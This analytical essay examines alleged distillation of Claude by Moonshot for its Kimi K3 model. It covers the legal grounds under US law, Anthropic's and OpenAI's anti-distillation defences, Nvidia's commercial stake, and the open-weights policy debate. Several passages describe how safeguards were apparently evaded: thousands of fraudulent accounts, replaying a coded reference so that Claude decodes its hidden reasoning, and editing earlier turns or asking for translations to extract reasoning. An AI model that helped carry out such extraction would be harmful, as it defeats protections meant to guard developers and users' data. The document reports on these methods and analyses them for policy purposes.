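Despite their public quarrel, Huang and the White House both accepted distillation as a method and condemned some ways of using it. Huang defended it as "fundamental to intelligence" but wanted consequences for violations of privacy or contracts. Kratsios called legitimate distillation "vital" to open innovation and objected to the large-scale, covert kind. Axios describes this as a distinction between small-scale or authorised distillation and distillation that uses fraudulent accounts or evasion. But Kratsios and Bessent called the covert kind theft, and Bessent was willing to punish the developer as a whole.

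If Anthropic's September account is accurate, Moonshot did both things Huang said should have consequences. It reached Claude through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. It also sent its customers' data to Claude. One user, who Anthropic thinks was probably connected with the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance footage of a single person in Chengdu. An engineer had exposed internal code and working passwords from several large Chinese companies. Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot told any of these customers that a foreign company would receive their data.

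Moonshot also found a way around the protection on Claude's reasoning. Anthropic gives customers a coded reference instead of the full reasoning, which Claude can use to look up the reasoning later in the conversation. Moonshot saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn the reference back into the original reasoning. It then trained its own models on the recovered text.

### What American law forbids

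Distilling a model is hard to call theft under US law, but some ways of getting access to the model are probably illegal, which is close to the distinction Huang makes. The table applies the main legal grounds to Moonshot and to an American company that only uses K3.

| Legal ground | Case against Moonshot | Case against an American user of K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Weak | Weak |
| Trade secrets | Weak for ordinary answers, stronger for hidden reasoning | Weak, but knowledge of the theft could matter |
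| Terms of service | Strong, if Moonshot or its agents accepted them | None, since the user never promised Moonshot's good conduct |
| Computer fraud | Plausible, if it used false accounts to get round bans | None, since the user never entered Anthropic's systems |

Copyright doesn't protect Claude's answers because it covers only works by human authors. Anthropic's software code has human authors, but distillation doesn't copy it. Sokhansanj warns that giving AI companies copyright in their models' answers would let them control what other people do with text the companies didn't write. Patent law doesn't fit either, and Sokhansanj notes that the American laboratories haven't claimed infringement.

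A trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Claude's ordinary answers hardly qualify, because anyone with an account can get them. The best precedent for a claim is *Compulife Software v. Newman*, in which a federal appeals court let a company sue over the mass copying of life insurance quotes from a public website. Any visitor could ask for a quote, but the defendants allegedly took enough to threaten the company's business. Sokhansanj thinks the case doesn't apply to distillation, because it concerned a private database and alleged copying of code.

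Sokhansanj wrote in July that the legal position would be different if distillers could get a model's full hidden reasoning, but that there was no evidence they could. Two months later, Anthropic alleged that this had happened. Anthropic encrypts the reasoning, and its tests suggest that training on the full version raises a student model's score by nearly nine points more than training on a summary. Both facts would help a trade secret claim, and a customer who gets the reasoning by trickery is in a weaker position than one who just reads an answer. A court would still have to decide whether text that Claude produces at a customer's request can be Anthropic's secret.

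Anthropic states on its help pages that its terms of service prohibit large-scale illicit distillation. But a breach of contract normally leads to a lawsuit for damages, which Anthropic would have trouble collecting from a company in Beijing. It also usually isn't a crime. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, merely by using information for a forbidden purpose when they were entitled to see it.

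The hacking law is more useful against people who get around a barrier. Sokhansanj thinks it could apply if Anthropic bans an account and the owner returns under a false name. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld the convictions of defendants who had used other people's details to get protected records from a public state website. The thousands of false accounts would therefore probably matter more in court than the training itself.

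American companies can also be accused of hypocrisy. Elon Musk testified in a lawsuit against OpenAI that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that AI companies generally distil one another's models. Critics of OpenAI and Anthropic also say that both trained their models on other people's writing, mostly without permission or payment. These are good reasons not to treat every use of a rival model's answers as theft, but they don't excuse using false accounts or secretly forwarding customers' data.

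### Companies that only use K3

An American company that downloads K3 has not created false accounts or broken a promise to Anthropic. Its clearest legal risk comes from trade secret law, which can hold people liable for using a secret they know, or have reason to know, was stolen. After Kratsios's post and Anthropic's September report, a company could hardly claim not to have heard the accusation.

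But a company can probably run a model without using the trade secrets behind it. In *Silvaco Data Systems v. Intel* (2010), a California appeals court held that Intel had not used another firm's trade secrets merely by running software that allegedly contained them. The court compared this to eating a pie without knowing the recipe. A company that runs K3 is in much the same position, since it never sees Claude's reasoning and couldn't extract it from the weights. A company that tried to recover that reasoning from K3 would have a weaker defense.

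The moral question is harder to decide. A company that pays Moonshot rewards it for whatever it did and may help fund the next campaign. Downloading the weights gives Moonshot no money, though it may help Moonshot's reputation. Either way, the company gets a cheaper model partly because someone else paid to develop some of the model's abilities. That is a reason to prefer another supplier when one is available, but it seems too weak to justify treating thousands of users as wrongdoers, especially when no one can say how much of K3 came from Claude.

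Moonshot may also have wronged its own users by feeding their conversations into Claude. Anthropic reports that many of the conversations that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot used this way came through services that people in the United States and Europe commonly use to reach AI models. Some contained names, email addresses and company data.

### Whether technical defences can replace sanctions

On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cited "early evidence" that new methods had cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) is more precise, reporting that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens.

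The first defence stops users from changing the earlier part of a conversation once Claude has reasoned about it. Distillers had been editing that text to trick Claude into revealing its reasoning. According to 许, the rule at first covered only accounts opened after 31 August for direct access to the models, so a distiller with older accounts could avoid it. In November, Anthropic extended the rule to all direct-access accounts for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

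The second defence is a pair of automated filters that look for attempts to extract reasoning, such as a request to translate it into another language. Anthropic says they wrongly flag fewer than one in 1,000 harmless requests. The third defence discourages repeated attempts. Anthropic sets tighter limits on accounts that keep trying, and since 24 September it has charged for requests that its most accurate filters block. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack.

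OpenAI reported similar progress in November. In its own tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. OpenAI measured how often known attacks succeeded in a test, while Anthropic estimated what real distillers obtained, and neither company can count attacks it failed to notice.

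A 99% cut would be a serious obstacle, but a 90% cut might not be. A 90% cut would leave Moonshot with 2.3 million of its 23 million exchanges, and Anthropic found that distillation can greatly improve a student model with fewer exchanges than the recent campaigns collected. The cut also applies to Claude's reasoning, while its ordinary answers and summaries remain available to anyone who can get an account. The student that learned only from summaries scored 71.8%, but without its score before distillation, we can't tell how much of that came from Claude.

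The defences also cause problems for honest customers. Some developers have to rewrite their software, and a few pay for harmless requests that the filters block. O'Shei objects that people who run AI agents need to see the reasoning, because it often contains the first sign that an agent is going wrong. Anthropic also gave up what it called meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, who had been paying for trillions of tokens.

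That cost gives less careful companies a reason to do nothing, and distillers can move to them. Zhipu, for example, switched from Fable to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because their safeguards were weaker. One company's defences therefore protect it better than they protect the American industry. If OpenAI, Google and the services that resell access adopted similar measures, distillers would have fewer places to go. Sokhansanj suggests that Congress or the antitrust authorities make it legally safe for competitors to share information about fraudulent accounts.

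Sanctions could punish a company for past copying, which technical defences can't do. But they wouldn't remove Claude's answers from Moonshot's computers, and a developer that already uses false accounts could keep using them. Technical defences are the better first response because they reduce future copying without taking any model away from American users. Sanctions would be easier to justify against a company that kept evading these defences, provided the government published enough evidence for others to judge the case.

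## Nvidia's stake in the argument

Huang's claim that "free AI should be great for hardware" is plausible and consistent with Nvidia's sales, but those sales might well have grown as fast without free models. Nvidia makes money when Americans run Chinese models, which is a reason to give less weight to Huang's claims about facts no one else can check, but not to arguments that others can test.

### DeepSeek, Kimi K3 and Nvidia's shares

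On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 15% in a morning because DeepSeek seemed to have built a strong model cheaply. The company lost about $600 billion in market value, according to McKenna's *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* (2025).

American technology shares soon began rising again after OpenAI, Anthropic and others announced investments worth many billions, according to InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Nvidia's financial year began on the day of the slump, and its revenue for that year was $215.9 billion, up 65% from $130.5 billion the year before. Huang had this in mind when he told Axios that the market had "misunderstood the impact of DeepSeek the first time" and was making the same mistake about Kimi.

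K3's release caused a much smaller one-day fall in Nvidia's share price. On Friday 17 July, the first full day of American trading after the release, Nvidia fell 2.8% in the morning, according to *Swings for AI stocks whipsaw markets worldwide, while oil prices keep climbing* (Choe, 2026). NBC Palm Springs (2026) reported that Nvidia finished the day down more than 2% and that a major index of chip stocks fell 1.6%. For a company worth about $5 trillion, a 2% fall is still a loss of about $100 billion.

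InternetUA links K3 to a larger fall, of about 10% in a semiconductor index over the whole week. If that is the index that fell 1.6% on Friday, which seems likely, more than four-fifths of the week's loss came before then. Choe reports that chip shares had already been weak for weeks because investors worried that prices had risen too far and that AI might earn less than promised.

The slump continued after that week. On 28 July the American semiconductor index fell by as much as 6% during the day, in its fourth losing session in a row (Roytburg, 2026, *‘A lot of panic around the AI investment’*). Moonshot had published K3's weights the day before, after the losing run had begun. Axios' *Investors cool on red-hot chip stocks* (2026) reported that most of the affected shares were still up for the year.

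Nvidia's shares recovered after the DeepSeek sell-off, but they had not made a similar recovery by the autumn of 2026. On 17 November they were down about 17% for the year, and the company was worth roughly $3.8 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia delivers strong results as investors weigh post-Huang future* (2026). By then investors were also worried about Huang's resignation and about tougher scrutiny of AI after the Democrats' election victory, so the fall is weak evidence of K3's effect.

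### What Nvidia's revenue can and cannot prove

Sales are a better test of Huang's claim than share prices, which reflect what investors expect. The following figures, in billions of dollars, come from Nvidia's published results.

| Period | Revenue | A year earlier | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to 25 January 2026, after the DeepSeek shock | 215.9 | 130.5 | 65% |
| Quarter to 26 April 2026 | 81.6 | 44.1 | 85% |
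| Quarter to 26 July 2026, in which K3 appeared | 96.2 | 46.7 | 106% |
| Quarter to late October 2026 | 115.8 | 57.0 | 103% |

Demand for Nvidia's chips did not collapse in the last quarter, the first to fall wholly after K3's release. In August, Nvidia (2026) had forecast revenue of $108 billion for the quarter, give or take 2%. On 17 November it reported $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centres. It also raised its growth forecast for the next financial year from 70% to 75%, according to *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026).

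But these results don't show that free models increased demand. If K3 had reduced Nvidia's sales that quarter by 5%, revenue without K3 would have been about $122 billion, and the published $115.8 billion would have looked just as impressive. Large customers also plan data centres long in advance, so many of the chips Nvidia delivered in the autumn probably went to projects that began before K3 existed. And if customers want more chips than Nvidia can make, demand can weaken somewhat before sales do.

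In the year after DeepSeek, the spending that revived chip shares came from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models. Huang said in Nvidia's August results that a year earlier "one lab alone was driving the buildout". If so, free models were not the main reason for Nvidia's growth in the months after DeepSeek. He named a "thriving open-model ecosystem" as a source of demand only in 2026, as one of several.

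Nvidia also funds some of the demand for its chips. It invests in cloud providers, suppliers and AI start-ups, and some of them use the money to buy its chips. The Straits Times notes that critics call this circular. In the six months to July, Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies and had revenue of $177.8 billion. If every dollar it invested had come back as chip orders, those orders would account for 24% of its revenue and almost half of its growth from the year before. The real share must be lower, since suppliers have little reason to buy Nvidia's chips in bulk. Still, not all of Nvidia's growth is independent evidence that customers want more AI.

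### When a lower price raises spending

Cheaper AI leads people to spend more on it if the *price elasticity* of demand, which measures how strongly use responds to price, is above 1. At an elasticity of 1, use rises just enough to offset the lower price and spending stays the same, while below 1 spending falls.

If the price falls from Fable 5's $50 per million output tokens to K3's $15, spending rises only if use grows to more than 3.3 times its previous level. If the elasticity, e, is the same at every price, use grows by a factor of (50/15)ᵉ. The following example is for a company that was buying 10 billion tokens a month for $500,000.

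| Elasticity | Growth in use | New monthly use | New monthly spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.3 times | 23 billion tokens | $348,000, or 30% less |
| 1 | 3.3 times | 33 billion tokens | $500,000, unchanged |
| 1.5 | 6.1 times | 61 billion tokens | $913,000, or 1.8 times as much |

Spending therefore may not rise even if Huang is right that "more use" will follow. At an elasticity of 0.7, use more than doubles, but the company still spends less.

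The elasticity is likely to be low where a company only wants to do its existing work more cheaply. According to InternetUA, the American food delivery company DoorDash lowers its costs by using Anthropic's models for its hardest tasks and Moonshot's for less demanding ones. Its spending on AI falls if it keeps the savings, but may rise if it spends them on tasks that used to be too expensive, such as having a model check every customer complaint. The economist William Stanley Jevons described a similar increase in 1865, when he argued that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. AI may well follow the same course, because many possible uses are still too expensive.

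The effect is much smaller for a customer choosing between K3 and OpenAI's best model, since K3 cost only about 10% less per task. Spending would then rise by about 5% at an elasticity of 1.5 and fall by about 3% at 0.7.

### Why chip demand can rise when spending falls

Nvidia sells computation, and AI needs an amount equal to the number of tokens multiplied by the computation each token takes. A token's price is a poor guide to the computation it takes, because the price also includes the developer's profit.

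If the price falls from $50 to $15 only because developers accept a smaller profit, each token still takes as much computation as before, so the need for chips grows as fast as use does. It rises to 6.1 times its earlier level at an elasticity of 1.5 and to 2.3 times at 0.7, even though customers spend 30% less in the second case. If the price falls because each token takes only 30% as much computation, the need for chips changes in line with spending. It rises to 1.8 times its earlier level at an elasticity of 1.5 and falls by 30% at 0.7.

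Huang's claim is strongest for AI that is free. When a developer gives away a model's weights, users still need computers to run the model. Chips and models are complements, like printers and ink, so a company that sells one benefits when the other gets cheaper.

His claim is weaker when a model is cheap because it is efficient. K3 is free to download, but it is also efficient, because it uses only a small part of its network to process each token. Analysts cited by InternetUA say that Chinese developers generally design their models to need less computation, partly because American export rules limit their access to advanced chips. Since Anthropic keeps Fable's design private, outsiders can't tell how much of the price difference comes from efficiency and how much from profit. But K3's size favours Nvidia, because even a company that uses the model lightly needs a large server.

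Some supporters of Huang's view point to Moonshot's shortage of processors soon after it launched K3. *Wall Street Misread Kimi K3* (Lango, 2026), an investment column, notes the shortage and argues that cheaper models may strengthen demand for infrastructure. The shortage suggests that K3 was popular, but Moonshot could run short even if demand were modest, because the United States bars Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips.

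OpenAI and Anthropic buy huge numbers of chips to train new models, and they pay for them with sales revenue and money from investors who expect large profits later. Free AI could also hurt Nvidia by reducing those profits, because the two companies might then have to buy fewer chips. Tony Sycamore, an analyst at the trading company IG, said K3's release had wiped $314 billion from valuation estimates for the two companies, according to *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026). Neither company had listed its shares, so only the estimates fell, and no one had to cut spending as a result. The laboratories spent more after DeepSeek, but they could do so only while investors were willing to fund them, which Huang takes for granted.

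### What Nvidia gains from Chinese models

Nvidia sells to developers of both open and closed models, so it can profit whichever kind customers use. An American hospital that rents Claude pays Anthropic, which buys Nvidia's chips. If the hospital switches to a downloaded copy of K3, it will probably run the model on Nvidia's chips or pay a host that does. In July, Huang advised renting closed models for most work and using open ones where necessary, which would bring Nvidia business in both cases.

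Nvidia also promotes particular Chinese models. In its August results, it mentioned a programme to make leading open models run well on its personal computers and workstations. The four models it named are DeepSeek V4 Flash, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, Diffusion Gemma and Nvidia's own Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. A ban on Chinese models would remove the first two and give Americans less reason to buy the machines.

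A ban would benefit Nvidia in some ways. It would remove some of the strongest competitors to Nvidia's Nemotron models and to Beam, which was developed by Reflection AI, a company Nvidia has invested in. But Nvidia gives Nemotron away, and its data-centre business takes in more than $100 billion a quarter, so wider use of AI is almost certainly worth much more to it than less competition for Nemotron or Beam.

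Nvidia's other large interest is the Chinese market. In its August and November forecasts, the company assumed it would sell no data-centre chips there, so any reopening would add to those forecasts. Huang had long pushed to keep access to the market, according to Reuters' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026). An American ban on Chinese models would probably make a reopening less likely, and Beijing might retaliate.

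Huang argues that shutting China out only pushes it to build its own technology. Z.ai already has a data centre that runs only on Chinese chips, as The Next Web notes. If Chinese developers moved to such chips, they might design future models to run best on them, and Americans who downloaded those models would have less reason to buy from Nvidia. Huang therefore has a commercial reason to want Chinese developers to keep using Nvidia's products, though his argument might still be correct.

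### The chips behind K3

When Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, he also wrote that it had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips and "has accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models". The United States bars the sale of Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips, which includes the GB300, to Chinese companies, and a government memo reaffirmed that ban in May. Kratsios published no evidence, and neither Nvidia nor Moonshot responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web.

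The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, was formally investigating whether Chinese companies such as Moonshot were using advanced American chips, a spokesperson told The Information. An administration official said discussions about putting Moonshot on the Entity List were preliminary. Kratsios said only that Moonshot "likely" used the chips in Thailand for training. Since 19 November, shipments of high-end chips to Thailand have needed individual American licences, according to Thailand Business News' *Nvidia Scandal Highlights Geopolitical Battle Over AI and Chip Exports* (2026).

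If the allegation is true, it weakens the fear that K3 made Nvidia's best chips unnecessary, because Moonshot went to some trouble to get them. It would also mean that Nvidia's products helped create the model Huang was defending. That would be awkward for him, but it wouldn't show that Nvidia knew who was using the chips, or make K3 more dangerous to an American company that downloads it.

### Megaspeed and Huang's resignation

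Questions about chip exports became a crisis for Nvidia in November. Huang resigned on 12 November after reports of personal relationships, including one with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. His resignation took effect immediately, and Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive, according to PBS News' *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026). US officials suspect that the Megaspeed executive had links to Chinese intelligence. China denies this, and Huang has told lawmakers he doesn't believe it.

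Whether Megaspeed passed Nvidia's chips to China matters more for Nvidia. In a joint statement on 16 November, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and had asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. No charges were public on 1 December, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

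Press reports make more specific allegations. Ma (2026), in *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says if Nvidia was a bank*, cites a report by The Information that Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary shipped at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China over two years. Bloomberg found Malaysian trade records showing that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it stopped all sales. It also found that Nvidia undercounted by 50,000 when it told US officials how many chips Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, relays both findings.

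Nvidia says its ban on Megaspeed has been in place since June 2025. A spokesman said the Commerce Department had since allowed Nvidia to send parts and replacement components to Megaspeed. The imports Bloomberg found were worth about $45,000 a chip, which looks more like new equipment than repairs. But the import records don't show that Nvidia sold the chips after June, since other manufacturers build and ship servers that contain them. Nvidia's accounts of the break have also varied. In November 2025 it told Bloomberg it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut off Megaspeed and had been told it didn't. In a call in the summer of 2026, Nvidia's general counsel told a White House official that the company had ended the relationship because of bad publicity, according to a person familiar with the call.

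Bessent, who had threatened Chinese developers with sanctions in July, had since become one of Nvidia's harshest critics. He told Fox News on 15 November that he wanted to know whether Nvidia had "a culture of compliance" and whether it had used shell companies to sell to China. CBS News' *Bessent says we "need answers" on role Nvidia played* (2026) reports that he said on 22 November that the government still needed answers, including whether "malicious actors" low in the company were responsible. By then Nvidia's board had hired outside lawyers to investigate and had set up a committee on national security and export controls.

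Huang was out of his job for only eleven days. Nolan (2026) reports in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* that the board unanimously reinstated him on 23 November, days after its chairman had said it did not intend to. Trump had publicly called for Huang's return and told CNBC "my intervention was very important", according to Huamani and Madhani (2026) in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. Trump also said that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang and that Nvidia should continue its internal investigation, according to Orton (2026) in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*.

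On 1 December, House committees questioned Huang in private for about 12 hours. He insisted that Nvidia had complied with all export laws and had not knowingly diverted chips to China, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026). In his written statement, he also said that Megaspeed had not diverted chips, Stanciuc reports in *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* (2026).

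But Huang couldn't say how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made on the company or why it had stopped selling to it, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). The committee's Republican majority, which was highly critical of him, wrote that summary. The committees have since released a 253-page record and counted 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know", according to EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026). A chief executive may honestly not remember the details of one customer, but if Huang doesn't know what checks Nvidia made on Megaspeed, his testimony is weak evidence about whether Megaspeed diverted any chips.

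### Nvidia's position since November

Nvidia has given no public sign of abandoning Huang's position on Chinese models. As interim chief executive, Kress told analysts on 17 November that it was "business as usual". Her reported remarks were about sales and products. She returned to her previous role when Huang came back.

Huang's tone on national security has changed since the July interview. He told Congress that national security "must set the boundaries". CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) compares his testimony with his earlier statements. This doesn't contradict his case against a ban, because he could still argue that a downloaded model in a sandbox is within those boundaries. But he has conceded that the government may put security ahead of sales, and officials who want restrictions can now quote him.

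### What a conflict of interest does to an argument

People with a financial interest in a claim may believe it and be right, but they would probably make it even if they didn't believe it or it were false, so hearing them make it tells us little.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a claim has a 50% chance of being true. If a neutral expert would endorse it 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, the expert's endorsement raises that chance to 80%. If an executive with a stake in the claim would endorse it 95% of the time when it is true and 85% when it is false, the executive's endorsement raises the chance from 50% to only about 53%.

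This discount applies when we have to take someone's word for something. Huang's denial that Megaspeed diverted chips is an example, because outsiders can't inspect the sales records and Nvidia could face penalties if it broke the law. His forecast that China has "zero possibility" of driving American companies out of business also deserves little weight on his word alone, though the American companies' sales figures support it.

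Nvidia's stake in the argument is not a reason to doubt claims that others can check. A security engineer can run K3 on a sealed server and check whether it attempts any outside connections. An economist can test whether companies spend more on AI after a price cut. Neither result depends on Nvidia's interests. Nvidia's difficulties over Megaspeed are a reason to doubt Huang's assurances about exports, but they don't affect what a downloaded model can do.

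People with a stake in an argument can also mislead without saying anything false, by choosing which true things to mention, so checking their claims isn't enough. Huang, for instance, left out customers who use K3 as a service when he offered reassurance about downloads. He predicted that free AI would increase demand for chips, but didn't mention that it might leave the laboratories less able to pay for them.

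OpenAI and Anthropic deserve the same skepticism. A ban on Chinese models would remove some of their cheapest competitors, and Sycamore's estimate suggests how much investors thought those competitors could cost them. When either company warns that Chinese models are dangerous, its word alone should count for about as little as Huang's word that they aren't. Anthropic's count of Moonshot's fraudulent accounts comes from records that outsiders can't see, so it deserves less trust than the tests of K3's hacking ability by government bodies, which don't sell AI. Those bodies may have political interests, but other researchers can download K3 and repeat many of the tests.

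Some of Anthropic's actions are more persuasive than its statements. It says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away customers it believed were distilling Claude. A company that had invented the problem would have had less reason to turn them away, although protecting its technology from competitors may be worth more to Anthropic than the lost sales. The decision supports Anthropic's claim that distillation is real and harms its business. It doesn't support banning American companies from using the resulting models, and Anthropic would benefit from such a ban.

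## The open letter and the opposing camp

Three days after his interview, Huang gained dozens of allies who signed an open letter, but the letter is about American leadership in AI and never mentions China. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two laboratories opposing him, had not publicly asked for a ban on American companies using Chinese models. Some of the measures they proposed could still prevent those companies from using particular Chinese models.

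### What the signatories argued

On 24 July, in his first post on X, Huang shared Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Palantir. Willison (2026) writes in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft "shepherded" the letter.

The signatories first argue that a university or small company can build on an open model without training its own or "paying frontier-model prices for every task". They add that open weights create competition among cloud providers and chipmakers as well as model developers, and make customers less likely to get locked into one supplier. They give no figures for these claims. K3 only partly supports the point about competition, since most of its first hosts charged the same price as Moonshot.

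The open letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" to security, because the developer loses control of the model and altered versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models of comparable ability because attackers will use advanced AI anyway. It also warns that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", which is almost what Huang had told Axios.

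The July attack on Hugging Face supports the case for open models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used open models in its defence because commercial closed models had refused, on security grounds, to analyse the attack logs.

The signatories also compare open weights with the open-source software movement of the 1980s, whose code now supports most of the internet. The comparison works well for cost and access but is weaker for security. A programmer can read open-source code, find the faulty line and fix it for everyone, but no one can read a model's weights this way, as the entrants in Jane Street's backdoor puzzle found.

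The letter asks policymakers not to confuse distillation, a common technique, with misappropriation, and recommends "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" for unlawful copying. Willison calls this support for distillation the one surprising part of the letter. Huang took a similar position in the interview. The letter doesn't specify which kinds of distillation are unlawful, which may be why OpenAI could later sign it while trying to stop others from distilling its models.

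### Open models in general, or Chinese ones

Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, notes that the letter mentions neither China nor Moonshot. The signatories ask for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared datasets and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions on open models". An official could grant the first two requests and still ban K3. The third implicitly counts against a ban, especially because the best open models in July were Chinese.

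Huang had been much plainer in the interview when asked about Kimi. He also told companies to rent closed models for most work, whereas the letter recommends keeping frontier-scale models for "genuine frontier problems" and running efficient, specialised ones everywhere else.

The letter's general wording made it easy to sign. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) listed 32 signatories on the first day, and Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which has the same text, listed more than 270 by 3 August. They include Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models. CrowdStrike was among the first 25, although its own tests had found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned Tibet. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list. The number of signatories is therefore good evidence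 that the industry opposed limits on open weights in general, but much weaker evidence that it wanted Kimi to stay available in the United States.

Some signatories did say so separately. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026), Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, said a ban would "create an awful precedent". Catasta also welcomed the price pressure from Chinese models and called K3 "pretty exceptional" at design.

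### The start-ups' appeal

Nearly 200 companies made a more direct request through a new group, the Little Tech Association. They wrote to Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kratsios, asking the government not to cut off Chinese open models. They argued that American leadership needs both excellent American open models and "continued access for U.S. builders to open models already available worldwide". HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI* quotes the letter, which Politico had obtained. The best-known signatories include Y Combinator, which invests in American start-ups and also signed the letter Huang shared, and Proton, a Swiss privacy company.

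The group wanted targeted safeguards, which its executive director, Harry Godfrey, called "a scalpel rather than a sledgehammer". Its members argued that a ban would not stop the models from spreading and would hand the market to a few giant companies. Suhail Doshi, who founded the start-up Particle, predicted "hundreds of companies that instantly die", according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*.

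That forecast comes from someone with a stake in the outcome, and press accounts of the appeal include no survey or count to support it. July prices suggest it was too pessimistic for many companies. A start-up renting K3 could have moved to GPT-5.6 Sol for only slightly more per task, and one using DeepSeek V4 could have tried a small American model. Serious trouble would have been limited to companies that had fine-tuned Chinese weights or promised customers to keep all data on their own machines.

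Cotton (2026), a critic of Chinese models and the Republican chair of the Senate intelligence committee, cites an estimate that nearly 80% of US start-ups build applications on them. This seems too high for start-ups in general, but would be more plausible for those that already use open models.

The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* adds that restrictions would deprive Americans of "visibility", because Chinese models would still exist but American researchers could no longer examine what everyone else was using. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, shared this concern about research. A ban on commercial use could exempt researchers and government testers, but it would still end the testing that ordinary companies do in the course of their work.

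### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

OpenAI came closest to proposing a ban, 16 months before Huang's interview. In a submission to the White House science office, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, compared DeepSeek with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Lehane warned against building on DeepSeek's models in critical infrastructure because Beijing could compel DeepSeek to "manipulate its models to cause harm".

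The submission also suggests security rules for data centres in allied countries, including a ban on Chinese-made equipment and on models "that violate user privacy and create security risks". TechRadar's *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek* describes the submission as a call to keep DeepSeek out of governments, armed forces and intelligence services. Under either description, the proposal is narrower than a ban on private American companies using Chinese models.

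By July 2026 OpenAI's language was milder. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), a company spokesperson said that Chinese advances "are not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a "coherent national framework". OpenAI did not explain how the framework would work. The headline goes further than the article, which describes both laboratories warning officials about risks but quotes neither asking for a ban.

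Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, sounded more hostile. Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) reports his warning of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology. Ball later said he was not calling for the government to discourage Chinese AI. On 23 July, Greg Brockman told reporters that "having more models is a good thing". Forlini suggests that OpenAI, having just been through a restricted release of GPT-5.6, also feared letting the government decide which models companies could offer.

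Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered on 27 July in a statement published by Anthropic that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". His greater fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than America's and use it for military superiority or repression, a danger that does not depend on whether American businesses use that government's models. He also fears that someone will use AI for a cyberattack or a biological attack. Amodei thinks open weights may increase this second risk, but doubts that a ban would help, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

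This is a strong argument against a ban, and it comes from a company that a ban would help. But it addresses misuse and great-power rivalry, and barely covers harm to legitimate businesses that use the models, such as a bank running a Chinese model with a hidden trigger.

Amodei agrees with the letter on access, customers' control and, for some uses, competition. He disagrees with it about whether open models make safeguards easier to develop and help defenders more than attackers. His example is biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone make a dangerous virus, while vaccines and other defences take years to develop. The letter discusses cybersecurity but doesn't address this argument.

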